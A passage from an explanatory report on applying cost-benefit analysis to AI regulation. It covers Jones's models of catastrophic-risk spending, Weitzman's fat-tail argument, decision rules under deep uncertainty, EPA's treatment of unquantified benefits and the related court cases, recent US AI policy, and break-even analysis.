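| None (baseline) | 15.8% |
| Money can remove only a fifth of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's output eliminates 20% of the removable risk, not half | 7.2% |
| Risk of 0.5%, not 1% | 8.3% |
| Danger arrives in 20 years, not ten | 10.2% |
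| Risk of 2%, not 1% | 23.2% |
| People also care about a future population as large as today's | 29.5% |

Jones also ran 10 million simulations with randomly chosen assumptions. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1% of GDP, but it was zero in a third of the runs, because the risk was very small or the money did little good. In an interview with Gilson (2026), Jones put the minimum at 1% of American GDP, more than $310 billion a year, and said that the right amount was far above current spending.

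These percentages look much too high on Jones's own figures. At the baseline, 15.8% of GDP for ten years is 1.58 years of output, and it lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. But if removing the whole 1% is worth 1.2 years of output, removing a third of it is worth only 0.4 years:

Cost: 15.8% × 10 years = 1.58 years of output

Benefit: 0.33% × 120 years = 0.4 years of output

The recommended programme would cost about four times what its benefits are worth, probably because of a mismatch of units. The model values a life in years of consumption but appears to count ten years of spending as if it were one year's. With both in the same units, even the first dollar spent in the baseline case buys only about 42 cents' worth of safety, so the best amount to spend is zero.

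That does not mean safety spending is wasteful. The result depends on the assumption that spending an entire year of American output, about $31 trillion, would remove only a quarter of the total risk. Nobody has evidence for that figure, and it is very pessimistic. If 1% of one year's output could achieve the same reduction, the spending would be worth about 30 times its cost. There is a large body of evidence on the value of a life, and there are at least surveys on the probability of catastrophe, but there is almost no evidence on how much spending reduces the risk. The answer depends on that effect, and it is the number a regulator considering a testing duty needs most.

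### Growth against survival

In Jones's spending model, people get AI's benefits whatever they do. In an earlier paper, *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) instead considers whether people should use a dangerous AI at all if it also makes them much richer.

Suppose AI raises growth to 10% a year, but each year of use carries a 1% chance of killing everyone. A year of life in the United States is worth about $250,000, roughly six times what an average person consumes in a year. A 1% chance of losing that is equivalent to a 6% cut in consumption, which is less than the 10% gain, so it makes sense to keep using AI. If the yearly risk is 2%, the loss is equivalent to 12%, so it makes sense to stop at once. Jones calls these risk figures "completely made up" and chose them to show how sharply the answer can change.

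The calculation also changes as people get richer, because each extra dollar matters less to them and staying alive matters more. If running the AI carries a 1% yearly risk of extinction, people should stop when a year of life is worth ten times their annual consumption. How soon that happens depends on how quickly an extra dollar loses value as consumption grows. If doubling someone's consumption halves the value of an extra dollar, people should run the AI for 40 years. They would become 55 times richer and accept a one in three chance of extinction. If doubling consumption cuts the value of an extra dollar to a quarter, they should stop after four and a half years, when they would be 57% richer and would have taken a 4% risk of extinction.

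In a fuller version of the model, the danger comes once, when people first use the technology. Jones calculates the largest risk worth accepting.

| Value of an extra dollar after consumption doubles | AI raises growth to 10% | AI also halves the death rate | Unlimited consumption at once, same death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| About half | 35% | 57% | 93% |
| A quarter | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% |
| An eighth | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% |

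In the lower two rows, even unlimited wealth justifies only a small risk, because there is a ceiling on how much better off consumption can make anyone. Longer lives raise the acceptable risk far more. If AI doubles life expectancy from 100 years to 200, people can gain years of life as well as lose them, and extra years do not lose their value as extra dollars do. Caring more about the future therefore does not always favour caution, contrary to a common view. When Jones put more weight on future people in the unlimited-wealth case, the acceptable risk in the middle row fell from 7.1% to 3.1% without longer lives, but rose from about 30% to 91% with them.

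AI therefore also has a small chance of producing very large benefits, which are as poorly measured as the catastrophic harms. There is no more frequency data on 10% annual growth or a halved death rate than on extinction, and ordinary productivity forecasts do not cover such outcomes. An impact assessment that counted a small chance of preventing catastrophe among a rule's benefits, but left a small chance of forgoing cures for most diseases out of its costs, would replace one bias with another.

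However, few rules force a choice between using AI now and never using it. Jones acknowledges that he leaves out safety research and the option of waiting until the risk falls. Tom Houlden's *‘The AI Dilemma’: An Extension for EAs* considers a pause and also lets the economy grow by other means in the meantime, which weakens the case for accepting high risks. If people will be fairly rich in 30 years anyway, they have less to gain by taking the risk today. A short delay sacrifices far less than a ban, and it can be very valuable if developers use the time to make the model safer, but otherwise it only postpones the same risk.

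### When the rarest losses dominate the total

Jones assumes a single disaster of a known size. In 2009 the Harvard economist Martin Weitzman, writing about climate change, studied a harder case in which losses have no obvious upper limit.

Suppose there is a 10% chance of losing $1 billion, a 1% chance of losing $10 billion, a 0.1% chance of losing $100 billion, and so on. Each step adds $100 million to the expected loss, so the total grows without limit. If the chance instead falls a hundredfold at each step while the loss still grows tenfold, the steps add $100 million, $10 million, $1 million and so on, and the total approaches about $111 million. Economists call a distribution fat-tailed if probability falls slowly as outcomes become more extreme. When it falls as slowly as in the first example, an analyst who ignores outcomes below some small probability can miss nearly all of the expected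 loss.

Weitzman argued that having few past observations gives a risk a fat tail, meaning that extreme results are more likely than a standard bell curve would suggest. The analyst has to estimate both the average outcome and how widely outcomes vary, and any doubt about the spread makes extremes more likely. He combined this with a common assumption in economics, that each further dollar lost hurts more, without limit, as people approach having nothing. Together these make the expected loss infinite, which implies that society should be willing to give up almost everything for a slight reduction in the risk. He called this result the dismal theorem.

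The main objection is that the infinity comes from the assumptions, not from facts about the climate. William Nordhaus, who pioneered economic models of climate change, pointed out that the result disappears if the tail is thinner or if the possible loss has a limit. He also noted that the result would justify unlimited spending on any remote danger, such as an asteroid, though no society spends that way. Weitzman accepted that an analyst would have to set some limit on the loss, but replied that the answer then depends heavily on that limit, which nobody can observe.

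If analysts count only people alive now, the estimated harm from AI has an upper limit, which is the value of everyone's life. At $10 million per person, the American total is the $3.4 quadrillion in the table above. Counting future generations raises the limit, and people disagree enormously about how much. Shulman and Thornley, in a chapter on how much governments should pay to prevent catastrophes, argue that governments don't need to settle this. In their view, an argument that relies on all future people implies that the present generation should bear extreme costs, which no democratic government could accept. They think ordinary cost-benefit analysis, with the usual value for living people, already supports spending much more on catastrophic risks than governments now do.

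Weitzman's argument is still a useful warning about averages. If an analyst reports only a central estimate of AI harm, readers may not notice that most of the expected loss lies in outcomes the estimate excludes. Nordhaus himself favoured paying an insurance premium against climate disasters, though he admitted its proper size was hard to work out.

### Choosing without probabilities

If nobody can defend any probability, an official can still compare options by their possible outcomes. Farber (2022), in *Catastrophic Uncertainty and Regulatory Impact Analysis*, reviews ways for American agencies to do this and gives runaway AI as an example of a catastrophe without precedent. He criticises the 2003 text of Circular A-4, which is in force again. That text allows agencies to present several scenarios without probabilities when the science is too uncertain, but it does not explain how to construct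 the scenarios or how to choose a policy afterwards.

Farber starts with how people react to unknown odds. In a classic experiment, people bet on the colour of a ball drawn from one of two urns. They know that the first holds half red balls and half blue, but they don't know the mix in the second. Most prefer the first urn whichever colour they bet on. In the experiment this looks irrational, because if the second urn is less than half red, it must be more than half blue. Farber defends the reaction outside the laboratory, where a person who doesn't know the mix may also be wrong about which colours are in the urn. Similarly, when an official has two conflicting models of AI, both models may be wrong.

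The following example uses invented figures to compare his methods. A government is choosing between no new rule, a testing requirement, and a long ban on more powerful AI. The figures are gains or losses in billions of dollars compared with today.

| | AI is very useful and safe | AI is moderately useful | A major AI disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No new rule** | 1,000 | 100 | −2,000 |
| **Testing duty** | 900 | 80 | −600 |
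| **Long ban** | 0 | 0 | −100 |

The ban still shows a loss in the last column, because a disaster abroad could do some damage at home.

With a probability for each outcome, officials could choose by comparing expected gains. Suppose the chance of a moderately useful AI is 80%. If the disaster has a 1% chance and the very useful AI 19%, having no rule has the higher expected gain, at $250 billion compared with $229 billion for testing. If the disaster has a 5% chance and the very useful AI 15%, testing has the higher expected gain, at $169 billion compared with $130 billion. Estimates of extinction risk differ by far more than four percentage points, so two officials who trust different forecasters could reach opposite conclusions from the same table.

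Without probabilities, the simplest approach is maximin, which means choosing the option with the best worst case. The worst cases are −2,000, −600 and −100, so the maximin choice is the ban. That would be true even if the very useful AI were worth $100 trillion, because only the worst outcomes count. Farber considers maximin a blunt tool when precaution means giving up large benefits.

He prefers a method that weights the best and worst cases. An official chooses a weight for the worst case, higher for a pessimist and lower for an optimist, and the rest goes to the best case. With equal weights:

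No new rule: 50% × 1,000 + 50% × (−2,000) = −500

Testing duty: 50% × 900 + 50% × (−600) = 150

Long ban: 50% × 0 + 50% × (−100) = −50

The testing duty wins, and would also win with any weight on the worst case between about 7% and 64%. The ban wins above that range, and having no rule wins below it. An extension of the method also counts the middle outcome. If the best, middle and worst outcomes each get a third of the weight, the three options score −300, 127 and −33, and testing wins again.

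The third approach looks for a robust choice, one that does tolerably well in many possible futures instead of best in one. If the government decides that a loss of more than $1 trillion is unacceptable, it can rule out the first option and take the more attractive of the other two, which for most people would be testing. With a limit of $500 billion, only the ban would remain. Researchers at the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute, use computers to run each plan through hundreds or thousands of sets of assumptions. They look for the conditions in which it fails, change the plan and run it again. An AI example is the essay *Radical Optionality*, which proposes avoiding heavy regulation for now while building the government's ability to regulate well if the need becomes clear.

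Farber likes the weighted method because it takes only simple arithmetic and relies on three judgments that a politician can make: the best outcome plausible enough to consider, the worst such outcome, and how pessimistic to be. More complex methods require the analyst to estimate how likely each possible set of probabilities is, which raises the same problem again under deep uncertainty.

Limiting maximin to "plausible" scenarios still requires a judgment about probability, because an analyst who excludes a disaster as too far-fetched has judged it very unlikely. The choice of scenarios can also decide the result. Suppose the government adds a future in which a pandemic strikes and only advanced AI can produce a vaccine in time, with losses of $200 billion under no rule, $300 billion under testing and $3 trillion under the ban. The ban now has the worst outcome, so maximin switches to the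 testing duty even though no fact about AI has changed.

### Can an unlikely catastrophe justify anything?

Critics of regulating on the basis of catastrophic risk worry that a large enough possible disaster could justify any rule, however unlikely the disaster. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging, after a thought experiment in which a stranger demands your wallet and promises a reward so large that the expected value favours handing it over, however little you believe him. In *Rules for Robots*, a paper on AI governance for the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a think tank that favours limited regulation, the regulatory economist James Broughel advises policymakers to avoid this trap and weigh tradeoffs. Kogan (2025) raises a legal objection in *Artificial Intelligence, Existential Risk, and the First Amendment*. He argues that the extinction risk from sophisticated AI is too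 slight to override constitutional protection of speech, and that the First Amendment usefully blocks rules aimed at speculative dangers.

The usual reply is that the probabilities are not tiny. The essay *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* reports that when its author asked people working in AI safety about extinction within ten years, they gave figures like 10%, 20% or 50%, odds that people deal with every day. This answers the objection that the argument rests on one chance in a sextillion. It is weaker evidence that the risk is high, because people who work on preventing a disaster are more likely than others to expect it.

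The ceiling on the loss is a better protection against the mugger. If the most that Americans can lose is $3.4 quadrillion, a one in a billion chance of losing everything has an expected loss of $3.4 million, which is too little to justify much regulation. A one in a million chance has an expected loss of $3.4 billion. The mugger's argument works only if the reward can grow faster than the probability shrinks, and ordinary cost-benefit analysis doesn't allow that. Giving weight to trillions of future people removes the ceiling and brings the problem back.

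Maximin is more vulnerable to the objection, because it gives a one-in-a-billion disaster the same weight as a likely one. Tokson, who recommends maximin for AI, restricts it to cases with a "nontrivial" risk of catastrophe. That restriction is sensible, but it makes the argument depend on a rough probability. The precautionary principle, the idea that governments should not wait for scientific certainty before acting against serious harm, has the same problem. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that under international law this principle obliges states to reduce the risk of extinction from AI, since experts generally agree that the risk is not zero. But knowing only that a risk is above zero is not enough to decide how much a government should give up to reduce it, and many useful technologies carry such a risk.

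The law professor John McGinnis raises a different objection in *Accelerating AI* (2010). He argues that regulating dangerous kinds of AI is not feasible, and that because AI is so central to military power, holding it back would strengthen the worst governments. He wants the state to fund research on AI that will not endanger people, and adds that AI can help analyse the risks of other fast-moving technologies, such as biotechnology.

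The EU's AI law has been in force since August 2024, which partly answers the point about feasibility, though Druzin and colleagues note that the law does not directly address extinction. The military argument is harder to answer, because a national law can bind competing companies within a country but not a rival state. Jones told Gilson that the race between AI companies is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each gains by racing even though all would be safer if they slowed down. He suggested international agreements like those on nuclear weapons, but conceded that AI might be harder to contain.

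McGinnis's argument applies most strongly to bans and long pauses, and much less to a duty to test a model or report an accident, which need not slow a country's military at all. A cost-benefit analysis should include the argument as a scenario in which a hostile state takes the lead, with a large loss under a ban and perhaps a small one under a testing duty. A rule meant to prevent one catastrophe can make another more likely, and officials then have to compare two disasters without reliable probabilities for either.

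## What happens to a decision when effects have no number

Governments have to decide on a rule even when analysts can't put a monetary value on its effects. AI rules are too new to show what usually happens in such cases, so the best evidence comes from American pollution rules. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has analysed these for decades, and the White House, the courts and the press have all examined EPA analyses with missing numbers. The agency's 2011 limits on mercury and other toxic pollutants from power plants received all three kinds of scrutiny.

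### Missing benefits in 45 analyses

The law professor Amy Sinden (2019), in *The Problem of Unquantified Benefits*, read 45 analyses that EPA prepared for major rules between 2002 and 2015. All 45 left several kinds of benefit out of the total, and three put no dollar value on any benefit. In 36 of them (80%), EPA said the missing benefits were, or might be, important, significant or substantial. In 27 of those 36, it said so without hedging.

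When EPA left effects without a number, it blamed missing data and methods, and in more than two-thirds of the analyses a lack of time, money or other resources. It never argued that money was the wrong measure, so in Sunstein's terms it raised only the first objection, missing knowledge.

For the mercury limits, EPA priced only one health effect of mercury, the IQ points that children lose if their mothers eat contaminated fish during pregnancy. It counted only fish that people catch for recreation in American waters, although shop-bought fish account for much of the exposure. It left out heart disease. Sinden cites a 2005 study that put the heart benefits of cutting power plants' mercury at about 17 times the IQ benefits, so EPA may have priced the smaller part of the benefits.

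Most of the dollar benefits in EPA's totals came from cutting fine particles, which cause heart and lung disease and early deaths. Filters that catch toxic metals also catch these particles. In 15 of the 33 air-pollution analyses in the sample, EPA priced only the benefits of cutting fine particles, and in four more these made up at least 99% of the priced benefits. For 13 of the 15 rules that specifically targeted toxic air pollutants, EPA put no dollar value on reducing those pollutants.

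The 80% figure relies on EPA's own descriptions, and an agency defending a rule has a reason to call its missing benefits important. Sinden counted missing benefits but not missing costs, so her figure doesn't show that the omitted effects add up to a net benefit. She notes that critics have faulted analysts for paying too little attention to how hard costs are to estimate.

The EPA is probably better at pricing benefits than most agencies. In 2016, Jonathan Masur and Eric Posner found that only two of 106 analyses from across the American government fully quantified both costs and benefits. In Europe, Andrea Renda found that only 28% of the European Commission's first 70 assessments put a money value on at least some benefits.

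### From the summary table to the White House

Unless the summary table marks an effect that has no number, a hurried reader may count it as zero. EPA sometimes added "+B" to the total to stand for the benefits it could not price, but Sinden found this in only 13 of the 45 analyses.

In 15 of the 45 cases, the benefits to which EPA gave a dollar value fell short of the costs, or might have. The shortfall was usually more than half of the costs in at least part of the estimated range. EPA issued all 15 rules anyway. It described the missing benefits as important in eight of these cases but calculated how large they would have to be to make up the shortfall in only three, so readers of the other five analyses had to trust its judgement. The British government likewise preferred an AI option with a negative net total.

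These cases can't show how often a monetized net loss stops a rule, because Sinden's sample contains only rules that EPA issued. A proposal that officials dropped after seeing a large loss would not be among the 45, and one they weakened would appear in its weaker form.

The rule goes next to the White House review office. Susan Dudley, who once ran it, reported in 2022 that agencies withdraw about 6% of rules during review and that the office formally sends back less than 1%. Robert Hahn and Paul Tetlock concluded in 2008 that economic analysis rarely, if ever, determines an agency's decision. One reason is that agencies often write the analysis after they have settled on the rule. Another is that many analyses give reviewers little useful information. In 18 of Sinden's 45 cases, EPA estimated costs and benefits for only one option, so a reviewer could not use the figures to argue for a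 different one.

Review matters more for narrow technical rules. If an agency has estimated the costs and benefits of five possible limits on a pollutant in dollars, reviewers can press for the one with the highest net benefit, and effects without a dollar value don't influence that comparison. An AI rule could be this kind of rule if it set a threshold of computing power above which developers must test their models. A general duty to manage serious risks would be much harder to adjust in this way.

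Shapiro (2025), in *Another Blow to Regulatory Benefit-Cost Analysis*, writes that when the analysis conflicted with a president's preferences, the preferences almost always prevailed, under both parties. He thinks earlier presidents at least felt bound to respect the method, and that a White House memo of October 2025 may end this. The memo cuts the review of deregulatory actions from 90 days to 28 and lists some benefits of deregulation that agencies need not quantify, including "increases in the scope of private freedom". Under the memo, an unquantified effect can therefore count in favour of repealing a rule.

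### What judges do with missing numbers

American courts can strike down a rule if the agency acted without adequate reasons. Agencies lose roughly three in ten of the cases brought against their rules, but few of these cases depend on the substance of a cost-benefit analysis. In those that do, judges care more about whether the agency explained itself than whether it put a number on every effect.

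In Business Roundtable v. SEC (2011), a federal appeals court struck down a Securities and Exchange Commission rule that would have made it easier for large shareholders to nominate company directors. The commission expected some companies to spend money fighting these nominations. It did not estimate how much, although figures from earlier contests were available, or explain why it could not. The judges wrote that the commission had "inconsistently and opportunistically framed the costs and benefits of the rule", and the rule never took effect. The court had more to enforce than it would have had against many agencies, because a statute required the commission to consider effects on efficiency and competition.

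Two years later the same court upheld a rule that made certain investment funds report data to the regulator of derivatives markets. The funds complained that the regulator had put no number on the value of preventing a financial crisis. The court answered that the law "does not require agencies to measure the immeasurable". Sunstein has suggested that courts might accept even a $600 million rule against financial crises without a figure for its benefits. The main benefit of an AI rule against catastrophes would be similarly hard to quantify, because it is also the prevention of a rare disaster that nobody can forecast well.

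Judges have also refused to let an agency treat an unquantified benefit as zero. In Center for Biological Diversity v. NHTSA (2008), another appeals court reviewed fuel-economy standards for light trucks. The highway safety agency had put no value on lower carbon emissions because published estimates varied widely. The court said the value was "certainly not zero" and told the agency to reconsider.

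The mercury limits reached the Supreme Court in Michigan v. EPA (2015). The law required EPA to regulate power plants' toxic emissions if it found this "appropriate and necessary", and EPA had made that finding without considering cost. EPA later estimated that the limits would cost $9.6 billion a year. It could put a price on only some of the benefits of cutting the toxic pollutants, and those came to $4 million to $6 million a year. Including the benefits of reducing fine particles brought the total to $37 billion to $90 billion a year.

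The justices ruled five to four that EPA should have considered cost. They did not require it to put a dollar value on every advantage and disadvantage, and they left open whether it could count the benefits of reducing particles. The limits stayed in force while EPA reconsidered. In 2016 it found that they were justified, partly because of benefits it could not price. In 2020, under President Trump, it found the opposite, mainly by comparing the billions in costs with the $4 million to $6 million in priced mercury benefits. In 2023, under President Biden, it returned to its 2016 view. Over those years, the weight officials gave to the particles and the unpriced effects changed far more than the science of mercury did.

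These cases suggest that a court would be more likely to reject an AI rule because the agency ignored a cost it could easily have estimated, such as companies' spending on tests, than because it could not put a dollar value on extinction. The bigger legal risk is probably that the court decides the law doesn't authorize the rule. In 2024 the Supreme Court ended the practice of deferring to agencies' readings of ambiguous statutes, so an agency that relies on an old law to regulate AI may lose before the judges consider its cost-benefit analysis.

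### How EPA stopped pricing cleaner air

Officials also influence which effects get a number. Sinden describes an early example from 2017, when EPA wanted to repeal a rule protecting wetlands. It cut the estimated benefits by 85% to 90%, largely by taking benefits it had previously given a dollar value and moving them to the unquantifiable category. The benefits that still had a dollar value no longer exceeded the costs.

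In January 2026 the agency did something similar for air pollution in general. In its analysis for a rule on gas turbines, EPA (2026) announced that it was "no longer monetizing benefits from PM2.5 and ozone" until it had enough confidence in its models. (PM2.5 means fine particles.) The New York Times reported in *E.P.A. to Stop Considering Lives Saved by Limiting Air Pollution* (2026) that the change would cover every proposal from the agency's air office. Reducing fine particles had accounted for nearly all of the monetized benefits in many earlier analyses, so the change removes most of the dollar value counted for clean-air rules.

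EPA said it didn't put a dollar value on the health effects because its single figures had given the public a false sense of precision, the effects of pollution are less certain where the air is already fairly clean, and an average benefit per ton ignores where the pollution ends up. These points are all true to some extent. But the usual remedy for false precision is a range, and EPA itself complained that it had published point estimates "instead of just ranges". It also kept putting dollar figures on uncertain costs in the same document. For example, it didn't know how many operators would buy a more efficient type of turbine, so it assumed two to four every five years and reported a net saving of $34 million to $87 million at a 3% discount rate. It could have given a range for health in the same way.

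The omission may have mattered little for this rule. *EPA drops consideration of life-saving impacts from air pollution rule* (E&E News) reports that the 2024 proposal, which was stricter, came with health benefits of up to $670 million. The final version changes much less. EPA's yearly figures, added together, show that emissions of nitrogen oxides, which help form fine particles and ozone, could fall by about 765 tons or rise by about 220 tons between 2027 and 2032.

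The change has larger consequences for repeals. In February 2026 EPA repealed 2024 amendments that had tightened the mercury and toxics limits. In its new analysis, EPA lists heart attacks, strokes, asthma and lung cancer among the effects of breathing particles but says it "did not quantify or monetize" any of them, according to Inside Climate News' *Without Weighing Costs to Public Health, EPA Rolls Back Air Pollution Standards*.

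EPA had recently put dollar values on such effects. In June 2025 it proposed to repeal limits on greenhouse gases from power plants, and its impact assessment estimated thousands of early deaths and tens of billions of dollars in health costs. A campaign group's press release, *Trump EPA Analysis* (2025), pointed out that the proposal itself omitted these figures. Seven months later the agency decided to stop producing such figures, and in September 2026 it completed the repeal. Resources for the Future's *Losing the Endangerment Finding* estimates that the health benefits lost from the repeal are worth more than twice the savings EPA claimed. The estimate depends on the kind of health model that EPA distrusts, but the savings would exceed the lost health benefits only if those benefits were less than half as large as estimated.

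EPA denies that it now values health at nothing. A spokesperson told ABC News (2026) that "not monetizing DOES NOT equal not considering" the effect on human health. That is correct both legally and methodologically, and the 2003 circular asks officials to weigh effects that have no price. But when officials say they weighed an effect in private, outsiders have nothing to check. EPA had apparently not reversed the change by 30 November 2026, when Farber (2026) wrote in *Regulatory Blind Spots* that agencies seemed blind to key benefits of the rules they were rolling back.

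### Headlines and budgets that count only costs

News reports about an analysis can leave out even the benefits that have a dollar value. When EPA repealed its greenhouse gas standards for vehicles in February 2026, President Trump said the repeal would remove more than $1.3 trillion in regulatory costs. McDonald (2026) explains in *EPA’s Misleading Claim of $1.3 Trillion in Deregulatory ‘Savings’* that this figure leaves out the standards' benefits, and that by one of EPA's own calculations the repeal could cost billions. In October the radio station WMAL ran the headline *EPA Says It Saved $1.6 Trillion in Deregulation* (2026). On 1 December, *The True Cost of Scrapping Vehicle Emissions Standards* (Knowledge at Wharton, 2026) reported an analysis that corrected EPA's assumptions and accounting errors and found a net loss of $670 billion instead of the net benefit EPA had projected.

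A headline that gives only a rule's benefits would be as misleading as one that gives only its costs. For example, a minister would mislead the public by announcing that an AI rule would prevent $50 million of fraud without mentioning that it would cost $80 million.

Regulatory budgets make this treatment official policy. In 2017 President Trump issued an order that capped the new costs each agency's rules could impose and told agencies to remove two rules for each one they added. President Biden revoked the order on his first day. In January 2025 Trump issued a stricter one, which requires agencies to identify ten rules to remove for each new one. It also set a target for the total cost of new rules in that fiscal year of well below zero.

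Suppose two AI rules each cost $30 million a year. One prevents $200 million of fraud a year and the other prevents nothing. Under a cost budget, an agency needs the same $30 million in savings from repeals to issue either rule, because benefits count as zero even when their value is certain. A new AI regulator would also struggle to find those savings, because it would have no old rules of its own to repeal.

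Supporters can reply that agencies must still show in the ordinary analysis that benefits justify costs, and that a cap makes them choose their most valuable rules first. Government departments work within spending budgets for the same reason. The argument would be stronger if agencies ranked their rules by net benefit before the cap applied, but the order rewards repeals that save money, however much protection they remove.

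### The case that costs go missing

Clyde Wayne Crews believes the larger omission is on the cost side. He works at the Competitive Enterprise Institute, the think tank that published Broughel's paper, and writes a yearly survey of federal regulation called *Ten Thousand Commandments*. American agencies typically issue about 3,000 final rules a year. The White House reviews a few hundred, and usually no more than a couple of dozen have dollar estimates of both benefits and costs. Crews thinks an official total based on so few rules is a very poor guide to what regulation costs. His own rough estimate is more than $2 trillion a year.

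He adds that agencies steer companies through guidance, notices and letters that don't count as rules, which he calls "regulatory dark matter". Even a full analysis tends to price paperwork and equipment but not the products that companies never develop.

The first two points concern rules and documents that nobody analysed, so their benefits are missing as well as their costs. They are evidence that the government knows little about the total effect of regulation, but not that the omitted costs exceed the omitted benefits. The $2 trillion figure has the same weakness as EPA's headline savings, since it counts only one side. The third point is stronger, because Peltzman's study of drugs and the research on the GDPR suggest that the loss can be large.

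### Predictions compared with results

Economists have also checked whether the estimates included in the total are accurate. In 2000, Winston Harrington, Richard Morgenstern and Peter Nelson compared the costs agencies had predicted for 28 rules with the actual costs. The agencies had overestimated the total cost of 14 rules and underestimated it for only three.

This looks like evidence that analysis is biased against regulation, but the economists found a more complicated cause. For EPA and workplace safety rules, the predicted cost per unit, such as the cost of cleaning up one ton of pollution, was often accurate, and the errors went in both directions. Agencies more often misjudged how much a rule would make companies do. Suppose an agency expects 1,000 companies to spend $10,000 each and prevent $30,000 of harm each. If only 600 comply, the costs and benefits are:

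Predicted: cost $10 million, benefit $30 million

Actual: cost $6 million, benefit $18 million

The agency overestimated both the cost and the benefit by two-thirds. The rule is still worth having, but it achieves less than the agency promised.

The White House budget office reviewed 47 rules in 2005 and concluded that agencies overestimate benefits more often than costs. The next year, Harrington corrected errors in that review and added cases. Across 61 rules, he found that agencies tended to overestimate both benefits and costs, with no clear bias in the ratio between them. The evidence on direct costs therefore doesn't show that the part of an analysis expressed in money consistently favours one side.

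The cost of the mercury limits is a later example of an overestimate. In 2023 EPA concluded that the limits had cost power companies billions of dollars a year less than it had predicted, partly because the companies installed less equipment than the agency had expected.

The 2000 study found that agencies consistently overestimated the unit cost of rules that used economic incentives, such as tradable pollution permits, because companies found cheaper ways to cut pollution than the agencies had foreseen. An AI rule that set a required result and let developers choose the method might also cost less than predicted. The forecasts for AI start from weaker evidence, though, and they rely on guesses about the quantity that agencies have most often misjudged. British officials guessed what share of companies would act on their rules, and California's economists didn't know how many companies used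 automated decisions.

Retrospective studies compare direct costs, and sometimes benefits that can be measured afterwards. They cannot measure a disaster that didn't happen or the value of a product that nobody launched, and this debate is mostly about effects like these.

### The AI rules that nobody assessed

The American record gives little support to some advocates' worry that cost-benefit analysis would prevent strict rules for frontier AI (the most capable models) by counting delayed innovation but leaving out catastrophes. White House reviewers seldom block a rule that the president wants, a broad safety duty contains few figures for them to dispute, and courts accept an unpriced benefit if the agency explains it. This doesn't show that the method is fair, because a biased analysis does little damage if nobody follows it. A president who opposes AI rules could still use an unfavorable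 total as a reason to reject one.

So far, most of the important American AI rules have not gone through this process. California adopted its frontier AI law in September 2025, and New York followed in December. Both laws require large developers to publish how they manage severe risks and to report serious incidents. In both states, agencies must assess the economic impact of the regulations they write, but legislatures don't have to do the same for statutes such as these. California's privacy regulator therefore had to estimate the costs and benefits of rules on hiring software, while legislators could regulate catastrophic risks without a comparable estimate.

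The Commerce Department handles export controls on advanced chips and models. Congress has exempted these rules from the usual duty to publish a draft and take comments. The White House may still review them, but companies and researchers don't get a draft analysis to challenge before a rule takes effect. The national security agencies may have good reasons for secrecy and speed, but the public cannot see how officials weighed lost sales and slower research abroad against military risk.

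The federal government's most direct intervention in 2026 was even further from ordinary rulemaking. An executive order in June called for a voluntary framework giving the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The same month, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the result as licensing in practice. Executive Order 12866 requires analysis of agencies' general, legally binding rules, so it does not cover a voluntary framework or an order to a single company. Nobody had to estimate what users lost while the models were unavailable, or what harm the withdrawal prevented. This is close to what Crews means by dark matter, although here the unestimated benefits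 could be as large as the unestimated costs.

Analysis could matter more if Congress creates a regulator. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three major proposals, none of which was law on 4 December. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models. The regulator's general rules, such as a testing standard or a threshold for coverage, would normally need White House review and, if expensive enough, a full analysis covering both tail risks and forgone benefits.

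Congress could decide how much a cost-benefit analysis counts. In 2001 the Supreme Court ruled that the Clean Air Act does not let EPA consider cost when it sets national air quality standards, so EPA cannot legally justify a weaker standard by showing that costs exceed measured benefits. An AI statute could contain a similar ban, or it could require benefits to exceed costs, in which case opponents could sue over any effect the regulator had not quantified. Even then, a decision to approve or block a particular model would probably not count as a general rule, so the regulator could make its most expensive and most valuable decisions without any cost-benefit analysis.

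## Break-even analysis: how large the missing effect would have to be

A regulator may have usable figures for what an AI rule costs but none for its main benefit. In break-even analysis, the analyst calculates how large the missing benefit would have to be for the rule's benefits to equal its costs, and officials then judge whether the real benefit is likely to be that large. Sunstein wants agencies to do this whenever they can't put a number on an important effect. He thinks people make the same kind of judgement in ordinary life. For example, someone who pays $40 extra for a direct flight has decided, without any arithmetic, that the saved hours are worth at least $40.

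### From a shortfall to a judgement

The analyst subtracts the monetised benefits from the monetised costs and divides the shortfall by the value assigned to preventing one instance of the missing effect, such as a death or a case of discrimination. The result is the number of instances the rule would have to prevent to break even, which officials compare with the available evidence on that effect.

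The shortfall for the American rule on rear-view cameras was between $150 million ($546 million − $396 million) and $355 million ($620 million − $265 million). Suppose that it was $200 million, that easier parking has to cover all of it, and that the rule put cameras in 4 million vehicles that would otherwise have had none:

$200 million ÷ 4 million = $50 per vehicle

If each vehicle lasts ten years and its driver parks twice a day, the camera's help with parking would have to be worth about 0.7 cents each time. Many people would find that plausible without a survey. Some buyers chose a car without a camera, which suggests they valued the camera at less than its price, but they may still have valued it at $50.

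The shortfall can also be expressed as a value per death avoided. If all the quantified benefits came from avoided deaths, valued at the $9 million Sunstein uses, that value would have to rise to between $12.4 million and $21 million for the rule to break even. The value actually required would be higher still, because some of the benefits came from avoided injuries and damage. A higher value is defensible when the victims are small children and the driver may be their parent, but nobody has shown that it should be double. Officials can also combine the two effects. If easier parking is worth $20 a vehicle, it covers $80 million, and the other effects have to cover the remaining $120 million.

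The department thought costs might reach $924 million. At that cost and with the lowest benefit estimate, the shortfall would be $659 million, or about $165 per vehicle, and the case for the rule would be much weaker.

### How Sunstein would discipline the judgement

An official who favours a rule can call almost any break-even value plausible. Sunstein suggests three ways to limit that freedom.

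**Bounds.** An agency that can't say exactly what an effect is worth may still know the least or the most it could be worth. Suppose a testing rule for hospital software has a shortfall of $20 million a year and would prevent 6,000 errors a year that each cost at least $5,000 to correct. Preventing the errors saves at least $30 million a year, and sparing patients suffering can only add to that, so the rule passes. The benefit of reducing a harm also can't exceed the total harm. If voice-cloning scams cost people $50 million a year, a rule against them with a shortfall of $80 million a year fails unless it has other benefits. When the break-even value lies between the two bounds, the agency can't tell from them whether the rule passes.

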